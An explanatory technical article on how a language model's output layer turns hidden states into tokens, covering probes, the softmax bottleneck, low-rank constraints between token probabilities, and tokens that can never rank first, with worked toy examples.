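# Can the output layer of a language model keep it from stating an answer it represents?

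## How does a hidden state become a written answer, and where could the answer be lost?

A language model writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Before each token, it computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state. The model's last component, the output layer, converts that vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can also inspect hidden states directly with probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from the vector, such as whether an answer is correct. Probes sometimes rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's own output does, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found in *Inside-Out* (2025) with three models whose parameters anyone can download.

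One explanation for this gap is that the final hidden state contains the right answer, but the answer is lost when the model converts that state into text. A competing explanation is that the answer never reached that state. The conversion takes only a few steps, most of them simple arithmetic, so we can list the places where an answer could be lost.

A model asked for the capital of Washington State may output "Seattle" while still giving a high probability to the correct answer, "Olympia", according to *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024).

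### Tokens, vocabulary and width

Each model has a vocabulary, a fixed list of V tokens. Frequent words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. For example, "Seattle" might be one token and "Olympia" two, "Olymp" and "ia", though the split varies between models. The hidden state at each position in the text is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width.

V is much larger than d. The table shows both sizes for five of the open models listed in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026). It also includes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, using sizes from Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

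| Model | Vocabulary size V | Width d | V divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 2,560 | 102 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 202,048 | 5,120 | 39 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100,278 | 4,096 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | about 160,000 | 7,168 | 22 |

The figures from Kadav and colleagues are counts of rows in the output matrix, some of which are padding. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for the gpt-oss tokenizer, about a thousand fewer than the matrix has rows. According to the report, vocabularies have grown so large because a bigger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, and the bigger parameter tables it needs add a negligible amount to models above 100 billion parameters. Width stays in the thousands even in very large models. DeepSeek (2026) reports a width of 5,120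 for V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network.

### From the last layer to the next token

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to a running vector at every position. Let r be that vector after the last layer, at the last position of the text so far. The model first normalises r. Many current models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides each number by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned weight γ:

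hᵢ = γᵢ · rᵢ / √((r₁² + … + r_d²) / d)

An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the vector before scaling and adds a learned offset afterwards. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods. The result of either method is the final hidden state, h. It does not depend on the overall length of r, so doubling every number in r leaves h unchanged.

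The unembedding, a matrix W with one row of d numbers per token, then gives every token a score. The score of token t, its logit, is the inner product of the token's row with the final hidden state:

zₜ = wₜ · h

In some models W is a separate set of learned parameters. In others, as *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes, it is the same table that converts input tokens into vectors. The softmax function finally turns the V logits into V positive probabilities that sum to one:

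pₜ = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V))

The output layer, which many papers call the LM head, is a single linear map (the unembedding) followed by a softmax. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) points out that architectures with very different inner layers share this design. There are small variations. For example, Gemma 4 passes its logits through a tanh function before the softmax, which limits extreme scores but keeps their order.

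A toy model with d = 2 and four tokens shows the whole path. Suppose that after the question about Washington's capital, the last layer outputs r = (7, 1), and that the weights γ are all 1. The root mean square of r is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so h = r/5 = (1.4, 0.2). The left half of the table below gives the resulting logits and probabilities. The right half gives them for the next step, which the model reaches only if it has just written "Olymp".

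| Token | Row of W | Logit after the question | Probability (rounded) | Logit after "Olymp" | Probability (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Olymp | (2, −1) | 2.6 | 0.40 | −1.0 | 0.01 |
| ia | (−1, 3) | −0.8 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| Tacoma | (1, −1) | 1.2 | 0.10 | −1.2 | 0.01 |

The logit for "Seattle" is 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the logit for "Olymp" is 2 × 1.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.6. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding 10 to all four logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The ratio of two probabilities is therefore the exponential of the difference between their logits. For "Seattle" and "Olymp", that ratio is exp(0.2), or about 1.22.

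A small change in h can change which token wins. The rows for "Seattle" and "Olymp" differ only in their second number, so the sign of the second number in h decides which of them scores higher. If the last layer had produced (7, −1) instead of (7, 1), "Olymp" would have scored 3.0 and won. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) makes the same point with a sentence about pouring milk, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits together doesn't affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it.

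The softmax yields a distribution, and a separate decoding rule then picks one token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so the toy model writes "Seattle". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the toy model writes "Olymp" in 40 of 100 attempts on average. Many systems sample from a shortened list. The developers of Kimi K3, for instance, ran its single-step benchmarks with a top-p value of 0.95. Under that setting, the sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.95 and drops the rest. In the toy model, this would keep the three tokens that start a city name and remove "ia".

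### From tokens to an answer

The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure. The layers compute a new vector from the longer text, and the same W turns it into new scores. Suppose sampling has picked "Olymp" and the last layer then outputs (1, 7). Normalisation gives (0.2, 1.4), and "ia" follows with probability 0.96.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For an answer a made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, and a question q,

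P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes each factor as a softmax of the unembedding matrix times the hidden state at that step, so the model applies its output layer n times to produce an answer of n tokens. In the toy model, "Olympia" has probability 0.40 × 0.96, or about 0.38, compared with 0.49 for "Seattle". Because no factor exceeds one, adding a token can never raise the product. An answer can also have more than one correct wording, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and the probability that the model gives either one is the sum of their two products.

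A language model can settle on some tokens of an answer in earlier layers than others. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as the location of the Statue of Liberty, where the answer "New York City" takes three tokens. They applied the unembedding to the hidden states of earlier layers, after a learned correction for each layer, and recorded the layer at which the eventual token first ranked highest. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, this was on average around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. They counted only cases where the model answered correctly. The figures suggest that, in those cases, most of the difficulty lies in the first token, and that the rest of the name follows more easily once that token is written.

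When a model reasons before it answers, as Kimi K3 always does, the hidden state at the start of the answer depends on all of the reasoning text as well as on the question. A name that appears in the reasoning has already passed through the output layer once.

### How a probe differs from the output layer

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical recipe for a probe of correctness. For each question the researchers take one correct answer and one wrong answer, preferably a wrong answer that the model itself produced. They run the model on the question followed by the answer and record the hidden state at the last token, in every layer. For each layer they then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies the hidden state by a learned vector v, adds a constant b and converts the result into an estimated probability that the answer is right:

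P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + b)))

They keep the layer whose classifier best separates right from wrong answers on a separate set of questions. Gekhman and colleagues use a similar method, but train the classifier mostly on questions that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. They reason that a classifier can learn to detect correctness only from examples in which the hidden state carries that information.

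Like a row of the unembedding matrix W, v is a list of d numbers whose inner product with a hidden state gives a score. But v is trained for a single task, on examples labeled "right" or "wrong", while the rows of W have to serve next-token prediction in every kind of text. A probe can also use a middle layer, while the unembedding receives only the final hidden state. These differences help explain why a probe can pick up something that the token scores don't reflect.

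### Where the answer could be lost

The output layer may be unable to produce the logits that the answer needs, which would be an expressivity loss. All V logits are computed from the same d numbers, so they cannot vary independently. In the toy model, the logit of "Tacoma" equals that of "Olymp" minus half that of "Seattle" for every hidden state. If a right answer required logits that did not fit this relation, improving the layers before the output layer would not help.

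In a readout loss, the needed scores are possible and the hidden state holds the relevant information, but the token scores do not depend on it. This would happen if the toy model's hidden state had a third number that was positive whenever "Olympia" was correct, and every row of W had a zero in the third place. A probe could read the number perfectly, but the number would have no effect on which token scores highest. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports something close to this. One linear probe recovered the correct option from the hidden states, another recovered the option the model went on to choose, and the two often disagreed. The result may not carry over to questions where the model must supply the name itself, because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct option and the model only has to recognise it.

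A spelling loss occurs when the scores favour the correct answer overall, but no single way of writing it scores highest. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The openings "Saint", "C" and "St" had probabilities of 0.244, 0.131 and 0.115, which add up to nearly half of the total. Greedy decoding instead chose "Mos", which begins a different answer, because it had the highest single probability, 0.312. Tokenisation can also cause an error later in a name, because a model can start a multi-token answer correctly and then continue it wrongly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

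The decoding rule may discard a complete answer even when it is the most probable one. Suppose an opening token has probability 0.5 but none of its continuations exceeds 0.6. The best answer that begins with it then has probability at most 0.30, less than the 0.38 for "Olympia" in the toy model. Greedy decoding still picks that token and does not revisit that choice. Gekhman and colleagues found that greedy decoding sometimes misses the most probable answer even when answers are short names. Sampling also causes decoding losses, because if the right answer has probability 0.6, four attempts in ten will on average produce something else.

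The toy model scores "Seattle" above "Olympia" as a complete answer, 0.49 to 0.38, and greedy decoding follows those scores, so the mistake is neither a spelling loss nor a decoding loss. The 0.38 shows that the hidden state carried some evidence for "Olympia". We can't tell from the scores whether the state held more evidence for "Olympia" that W ignored, which would be a readout loss, or whether the layers supplied no more than the scores reflect.

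The output layer is not at fault in that last case. A model can have a recall failure, in which a fact is stored in its parameters but does not reach the state from which it writes. Calderon and colleagues (2026), whose work Yeom and colleagues discuss, distinguish "empty shelves", facts a model never stored, from "lost keys", facts it stored but does not retrieve. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck even in the most advanced models.

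Probes like those described above cannot easily rule this out, because both *LUMOS* and Gekhman and colleagues take the hidden state after the model has processed a candidate answer. By then "Olympia" is part of the input, and the layers can use whatever the parameters associate with it. When the model answers unaided, it has to produce its first token from a state that depends only on the question. A model might well recognise "Olympia" as correct when it is supplied but fail to retrieve it from the question alone. In that case, no change to the unembedding or the decoding rule would make the model give the answer.

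## What can a low-rank output layer not express?

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that a model that computes V logits from only d numbers cannot produce some sets of token probabilities. They called this limit the softmax bottleneck. It does not by itself explain the gap between probes and stated answers, because the theorem concerns whole probability distributions, and a model can get a distribution wrong while still ranking the right answer first.

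### The rank argument

Imagine a language with four questions and four tokens. The questions ask for the capitals of Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana, and the tokens are "Olympia", "Salem", "Boise" and "Helena". In the texts of this language, the right capital follows each question 97% of the time and each wrong one 1% of the time. Yang and colleagues put the logarithms of such true probabilities into a matrix A, with one row per context (the text so far) and one column per token:

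| Context | Olympia | Salem | Boise | Helena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | −0.03 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 |
| Oregon | −4.61 | −0.03 | −4.61 | −4.61 |
| Idaho | −4.61 | −4.61 | −0.03 | −4.61 |
| Montana | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −0.03 |

A language model produces a matrix of the same shape, filled with logits. This matrix is HWᵀ, where each row of H is the final hidden state for one context. Each column of W is a list of V numbers. With d = 2, each row of HWᵀ is a weighted sum of the two columns of W, and the weights are the two numbers in the hidden state. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows we can pick such that none is a weighted sum of the others. Because every row of HWᵀ is a weighted sum of the same d columns, HWᵀ has rank at most d, however many contexts the language has.

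Only the differences between logits within a context matter, so the model is exactly right if and only if HWᵀ equals A with some constant added to each row. Choosing these constants well can lower the required rank slightly. Adding 4.61 to every entry above leaves 4.57 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank 4. Adding about 3.46 instead makes every column sum to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the other three and the rank falls to 3. The rank can't fall further, because any two shifted versions of A differ by a matrix whose rows are all multiples of (1, 1, …, 1), and adding such a matrix changes the rank by at most one.

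If the layers before the output layer can compute any hidden state for any context, the model can match the language exactly when d is at least the smallest rank among the shifted versions of A, which is 3 here. The corollary that Yang and colleagues call the softmax bottleneck is that if d < rank(A) − 1, the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one context, whatever its parameters. A has rank 4, so a model of width 2 must get the distribution wrong for at least one of the four questions.

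The proof assumes that every token has a positive probability in every context, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The language can be infinite, since a finite set of contexts is enough to cause the error if their matrix of log probabilities has too high a rank. The proof doesn't show how large the error is. A matrix can have full rank and still be extremely close to a low-rank matrix, so the error might be too small to notice.

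### Does real text have too high a rank?

Yang and colleagues could not compute A for English, because nobody knows the true probabilities. They hypothesised that its rank is high, possibly as high as the vocabulary size. Vocabulary size was then around 100,000, while typical widths were in the hundreds. One reason they gave was that next words depend on context in subtle ways. For example, "Korea" is likely after "north" in a news article about international politics but unlikely in a textbook on American history. Another was that if the rank were low, a few hundred basic ingredients, added and subtracted in different amounts, could account for every next-word distribution, and linguists know of no such ingredients.

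Their remedy was a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several hidden vectors per position, turns each into a full probability distribution with the same W, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. The averaging has to come after the softmax. A weighted average of the hidden vectors themselves is just another vector of d numbers, so it brings back the old limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the mixture lowered the perplexity of a recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next word, so lower is better.)

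Other papers keep a single hidden vector and change the function applied to the logits. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) multiplies the exponential of each logit by the sigmoid of that logit. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (Ganea, Gelly and colleagues, 2019) learns the function during training. Both functions increase with the logit, so for a given hidden state they don't change the order of the tokens, and greedy decoding would pick the same token as softmax would.

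These alternatives did not displace the ordinary softmax. In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) found that a mixture of three softmaxes lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 Small, an early transformer, only from 18.72 to 18.63 on web text. The mixture also increased the time per batch from 84 to 130 milliseconds. They cite *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, which tested whether models with higher-rank outputs perform better, for the view that rank alone cannot account for the mixture's gains.

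The most direct test of the high-rank hypothesis is in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026). Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each string. Most long strings occur only once and so have a single known continuation, which would make the test too easy, so Izzo sampled evenly across bins of length and frequency. Izzo then discarded the transformer and fit the counts directly, with one freely adjustable vector per string and one per token. Each vector had 2,560 numbers, which is the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

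The fit came far closer to the counts than any trained Pythia model, including the largest, 12-billion-parameter one. Rank therefore doesn't explain the gap between the models and their data in this sample. The comparison favours the direct fit because it covers only 84,000 contexts, while training involves roughly 300 billion predictions and a transformer has to compute each hidden state from the text. Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank structure would hold in a much larger sample.

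### Fixed equations between probabilities

The rank limit is easier to picture as a set of equations that the probabilities obey in every context. The toy model with "Seattle" and "Olymp" has one:

P(ia) × P(Olymp)⁶ = P(Seattle)⁴ × P(Tacoma)³

In the output matrix, the row for "ia" plus six times the row for "Olymp" equals four times the row for "Seattle" plus three times the row for "Tacoma". The logits therefore satisfy the same relation. After the question about Washington's capital, −0.8 + 6 × 2.6 and 4 × 2.8 + 3 × 1.2 both equal 14.8. The weights on each side add up to seven, so the softmax denominator cancels and the log-probabilities satisfy the relation too. A model with V tokens and width d has at least V − d − 1 independent equations like this. Olmo 3 7B has 100,278 rows of 4,096 numbers, so it has at least 96,181.

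Most of them involve thousands of tokens with odd exponents and have no obvious meaning. Chang and McCallum found a family that does. They consider a sentence in which a jester has to choose whether to bow first to a woman or to a king, and which stops just before naming the choice. "King" and "woman" should both be likely and everything else unlikely. But contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" by a similar factor, so training places the four rows of W near the corners of a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. If the parallelogram were exact, the row for "king" plus the row for "woman" would equal the row for "queen" plus the row for "man", and every hidden state would give

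P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

"King" and "woman" then cannot both beat "queen" and "man", because the left side would be larger than the right. We can also work out how much probability the pair can have. Two numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so P(queen) + P(man) is at least 2√(P(king) × P(woman)). All four probabilities together cannot exceed one, which gives

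√P(king) + √P(woman) ≤ 1

If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 0.25. If "king" has probability 0.5, "woman" can have at most 0.086. The probability of "king" can get arbitrarily close to 1, but only if the probability of "woman" is close to 0.

This restriction still holds in a wider model if the four rows keep the same relation, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues stops applying once d is large enough. Chang and McCallum also prove a version for any set of linearly dependent rows that lie on one side of a plane through the origin. For some subset of those tokens, no hidden state gives every token in the subset a positive logit higher than the logits of the rest. In the toy model, "Seattle" and "Tacoma" cannot both have positive logits above that of "Olymp", because the logit of "Olymp" is the logit of "Tacoma" plus half that of "Seattle".

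Trained rows satisfy such relations only approximately. If the two sums differ by a small vector ε, the ratio between the two products is exp(h · ε). Chang and McCallum give an example in which ε has length at most 0.01 and the hidden state has length at most 20. The ratio is then at most exp(0.2), or about 1.22, and the highest probability that two equally likely words can each have rises only from 0.25 to 0.26.

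To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they inserted pairs of words from a set of analogies into sentence templates and trained GPT-2 Small to predict the last word, which was always one of the pair. They kept W frozen and tested on pairs that did not appear in training. One sentence mentioned visits to Paris and Germany and ended just before naming the place the speaker preferred. The ordinary model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033. Their output layer, which extends the mixture of softmaxes, gave "Paris" 0.544, "Germany" 0.389 and "France" 0.064.

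An exact parallelogram cannot explain the first result, because it would make the product of the probabilities of "Paris" and "Germany" equal to the product for "France" and "Berlin". "Berlin", the fourth corner, was not among the top three words, so its probability was at most 0.033, and the first product was at least about 20 times the second. With a ratio of 20, the two right words could in principle have had probabilities of about 0.41 each. The geometry therefore allowed a better answer, and at least part of the failure came from what the model had learned. Chang and McCallum note that a model may fail to find the best hidden state even where one exists.

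The results for whole categories of words are mixed too. For the capitals of common countries, as the theory predicts, a mixture of three softmaxes lowered perplexity much more with pairs from opposite corners (from 3.30 to 2.18) than with pairs from neighbouring corners (from 2.42 to 2.26), where the equation causes no conflict. But for family words, the category that includes "king" and "woman", the drop was about the same for opposite corners (from 2.95 to 2.82) and neighbouring ones (from 2.38 to 2.27).

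### Two dimensions are enough for the top token

A model that only has to rank one token first needs very little width. Godey and Artzi prove that with d = 2, a model can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. They place the rows of W at distinct points on a circle of radius 1. To favour token t, the hidden state points in the same direction as that token's row:

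h = α · wₜ

The logit of t is then α, and every other logit is smaller because it is α times the cosine of an angle. At α = 0 all tokens have probability 1/V. As α grows, the probability of t approaches 1 continuously, so it passes through every value in between. The most likely token always has probability at least 1/V, so some α gives t the right probability. One dimension would not be enough, since on a line only the tokens at the two ends can have the highest score.

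The language of four capitals shows where the error goes. Put "Olympia", "Salem", "Boise" and "Helena" at equal distances around the circle, in that order. After the question about Washington, a hidden state of length 4.18 pointing at "Olympia" gives it the correct probability, 0.97. "Salem" and "Helena" get 0.015 each and "Boise" gets 0.0002, although all three should have 0.01. The theorem of Yang and colleagues guarantees a mistake at this width, and here the whole mistake falls on wrong answers. (The four points form a square, so the parallelogram equation holds for them as well.)

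With a realistic vocabulary, a two-dimensional output layer would need an impractically long hidden state. If 128,000 tokens are evenly spaced on the circle, neighbouring rows are about 0.00005 radians apart, and the cosine of that angle is only 1.2 billionths less than 1. To give one token a probability of 0.99, its logit has to exceed those of its two neighbours by about 5.3, so the hidden state needs a length of about 4.4 billion. Near 4.4 billion, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced 512 apart, so rounding would erase a logit difference of 5.3.

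In high dimensions, this limitation almost disappears. Random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with inner products typically around 1/64. Suppose the rows of W are 128,000 such vectors and the hidden state has length α and points along one of them. That row's token then has logit α, while the other logits stay close to zero. To give the token 99% probability, the exponential of α must be about 99 times the sum of all the other exponentials, which requires a length of about 16.4. RMSNorm with all its weights equal to 1 gives a hidden state of width 4,096 a length of exactly 64, which is more than enough.

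Training may also fail to find the parameters that let the output layer express an answer, even when such parameters exist. Godey and Artzi consider this problem more serious than the rank limit.

### Several likely tokens at once

On the circle, the second most likely token is always a neighbour of the first, so this arrangement doesn't work for text in which the second most likely token changes with the context. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, therefore ask how many of the top tokens can have accurate probabilities at the same time. They prove that even a randomly initialised W can give accurate probabilities to a rather large number, m, of the top tokens, and support the result with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive an upper limit on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix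 can specify.

The idea of the proof, as *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it, is to choose m tokens at random and solve for a hidden state that gives all of them the same logit. If W_S contains the rows of those m tokens and c is the list of desired logits, the shortest solution is

h = W_Sᵀ (W_S W_Sᵀ)⁻¹ c

It remains to prove that no other token scores as high, which is very likely if the rows are random and m is not too large compared with d. Lengthening h widens the gap between the scores of the m tokens and the rest, so the probability of each of the m tokens approaches 1/m. To give these tokens unequal probabilities, the numbers in c only need to differ slightly.

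We can roughly estimate how many tokens can share the top logit with the same 128,000 random rows of length about 1 in 4,096 dimensions. If the m chosen tokens all have logit c, the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about c√(m/(d − m)). The highest of them is likely to be below 4.85 standard deviations, so the chosen tokens stay on top for m up to roughly 170. Giving ten tokens a probability of 0.099 each requires a hidden state of length about 45. No W of width d can freely set the relative probabilities of more than d + 1 tokens, because the d numbers in the hidden state can control at most d ratios between probabilities.

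These estimates are for randomly chosen tokens, but the candidates for an answer are usually related, like "king" and "queen" or "Paris" and "France". The output matrix's rows for related tokens have structure that a random matrix lacks, so the experiments of Basri and Jacobs on trained matrices matter.

It's also unclear how a transformer would arrive at the right hidden state. The Bloom filter post calls it implausible that trained networks use the formula above, since it requires the exact inverse of a matrix that changes with every input. The post trains a tiny network, with one hidden layer, to give equal probability to a few randomly chosen tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. The network assigned each token a random-looking subset of its dimensions. It marked every dimension that belonged to a chosen token, and gave the highest logit to each token whose whole subset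 was marked. When this scheme failed, an extra token usually shared the probability with the chosen ones, which stayed near the top. The post gives evidence that ordinary training can find a solution that needs little computation, but not that large models work this way.

### One right answer and many

For a question with one right answer, such as the capital of Washington, the rank limit alone does not prevent the model from giving that answer. Each token of the answer has to score highest at its step, and a width of two or more makes this possible for every token in the vocabulary, though a particular trained W may still rule some tokens out. The limit can matter when the evidence in the hidden state is split. If a model gives equal scores to two candidates at opposite corners of an exact parallelogram, at least one of the other two corners scores as high or higher. Greedy decoding could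 then output a word that the question gave no reason to consider. This problem doesn't arise when the hidden state clearly favours the right answer, because one corner can score high and its opposite low without violating the equation.

A low-rank output layer is more likely to cause wrong answers when a question has several right ones. Suppose the training text continues a sentence with "king" half the time and "woman" the other half, and the output layer's rows for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form an exact parallelogram. The distribution with the lowest training loss then gives each of the four words a probability of 0.25, so sampling from it produces "queen" or "man" half the time. A model that always produced "king" would always give an acceptable answer, but it would have a higher training loss because it would give "woman" too little probability. Training rewards matching the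 distribution of the text, not just giving an acceptable answer.

Chang and McCallum used ProtoQA, a dataset of questions that each have many acceptable answers, to measure how much this matters for real questions. One question is what people usually do before they leave for work, and common answers are to take a shower and to have breakfast. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with the ordinary output layer and with their extended mixture, then compared the most frequent answers in 150 samples per question with the answers people had given. Both versions scored 34.1% when only the top answer was counted. When the top five were counted, the ordinary layer scored 37.8% and the extended mixture 38.6%, each with a standard error of 0.4 points.

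## Are there tokens that a model can never rank first?

With a suitable output matrix W, a model of width two or more could rank any token first, but training may not produce such a matrix. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that if a token's row of W lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, no hidden state can rank that token first. Greedy decoding then never outputs the token, whatever the earlier layers compute.

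### A row inside the others

For example, a model of width 2 might answer a question about the capital of Australia with one of four tokens. The table gives each token's row of W, along with its logit and probability for two hidden states.

| Token | Row of W | Logit at (1, 1) | Probability | Logit at (0.22, 0.20) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
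| Melbourne | (0.87, −0.5) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Perth | (−0.87, −0.5) | −1.37 | 0.05 | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Canberra | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The row for "Canberra" is a mixture of the other three:

(0.1, 0.1) ≈ 0.40 × (0, 1) + 0.36 × (0.87, −0.5) + 0.24 × (−0.87, −0.5)

Every logit is the inner product of a row with the same hidden state, so the logit of "Canberra" is always the same weighted average of the other three logits. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one other city always has a logit at least as high as that of "Canberra". Even when the hidden state is (1, 1), which points in exactly the direction of the "Canberra" row, the logit of "Sydney" is 1.0 and that of "Canberra" is 0.2.

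The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Demeter and colleagues proved that a token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows always has a lower probability than some token on the edge of the hull.

When the rows lie on a circle, none of them is inside the hull of the others, so every token can come first. In the city model, moving the row for "Canberra" to (0.4, 0.4) would put it beyond the line between "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and some hidden states would then rank "Canberra" first. But W is fixed after training, and the layers can only change the hidden state.

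Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call a token that can never rank first "unargmaxable" in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. They explain the problem by counting rankings. Four tokens have 24 possible rankings, but at width 2 any given set of rows allows at most 12 of them, and the rows determine which 12. In the city model, those 12 are the rankings that put "Canberra" second or third.

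Sampling can still produce "Canberra". At the second hidden state in the table its probability is 0.254, which is the highest it can reach. More generally, if a token's row is a mixture of k other rows with weights a₁ to a_k, its probability is at most

1 / (1 + exp(H)), where H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + a_k ln a_k)

H is the entropy of the weights, about 1.08 for "Canberra". If one other token has nearly all the weight, H is close to zero and the limit on the token's probability is close to 50%. If the token's row is the plain average of 100,000 other rows, the limit is about 1 in 100,000, so sampling would almost never produce the token either. Normalisation can lower the limit further. In the city model, RMSNorm with weights of 1 would give every hidden state a length of 1.41, which would limit the probability of "Canberra" to about 22%.

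Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that the 50% limit also applies to longer outputs. If an output had more than half the total probability, each of its tokens would rank first at its step, and greedy decoding would produce it.

### Early evidence from small models

Rare words are most at risk, because training tends to give them short rows, which lie near the middle. Demeter and colleagues give the example of "the United States of America". "America" is fairly infrequent but almost certain after "the United States of". If its row were inside the hull, the model could not give it a high probability even in that context.

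They trained recurrent language models with widths of 50, 100 and 200 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate detector. In the models with an ordinary softmax, it classified 6,155 words as inside the hull at width 50 and 2,064 at width 200. These counts depend partly on a detector threshold, which they set to the lowest value that flagged at least 1,000 words.

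The highest probability that the model gave each word anywhere in the training text is better evidence. At width 200, the average of this probability over the top 500 words in each group was 99.0% for words that the detector did not flag and 0.1% for interior words. A trigram model, which predicts the next word from counts of three-word sequences, gave the interior words 12.5% on average, so the training text did contain contexts where these words were fairly likely.

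The effect was weaker in models with a mixture of softmaxes, where the average for interior words rose from 0.4% at width 50 to 40.0% at width 200. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a mixture, because a word that comes second in each of several softmaxes, behind a different word each time, can still come first in their average.

Demeter and colleagues concluded that the effect is limited at larger widths, although they expected larger vocabularies to offset this reduction at least partly. Williams (2024) argues in *Stolen Attention in Transformers* that the effect matters little at the widths of modern transformers, because with so many dimensions, even a short row is likely to stick out of the hull in at least one.

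### An exact test

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximate detector with a test that gives a definite answer for each token. Token t ranks first at hidden state h if

(wᵢ − wₜ) · h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0 for every other token i

Here b is a bias, a learned number that some output layers add to each token's logit. Each inequality restricts h to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The token is unargmaxable if no point lies in all V − 1 half-spaces. For "Canberra" without a bias, we can multiply the three inequalities by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 and add them. The left sides cancel, which leaves 0 < 0, so no hidden state satisfies all three.

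For a real vocabulary, they use a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It looks for the largest ball that fits in the region where t wins:

maximise r, subject to (wᵢ − wₜ) · h + r‖wᵢ − wₜ‖ ≤ bₜ − bᵢ for every other token i

If the programme finds a solution, its centre h is a hidden state that ranks t first, and the radius r indicates how far h can move in any direction with t still ranked first. If there is no solution, t is unargmaxable.

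The linear programme is slow for vocabularies of more than about 1,000 tokens, so Grivas and colleagues first run a quick search. It starts with a hidden state equal to the output-layer row of the token being tested. If another token ranks first, the search reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two tokens score equally, which puts the tested token ahead of the other one. It then checks the ranking again, and repeats this for up to 2,500 steps.

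Suppose the row for "Canberra" were (0.4, 0.4). The search would start with that row as the hidden state, where "Sydney" ranks first. One reflection leads to (0.52, 0.22), where "Melbourne" ranks first, and a second leads to (0.48, 0.31), where "Canberra" ranks first with a score of 0.313, against 0.306 for the next token. With the original row, (0.1, 0.1), the search would never find a hidden state that ranks "Canberra" first. A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unargmaxable, so the linear programme checks every token for which the search fails.

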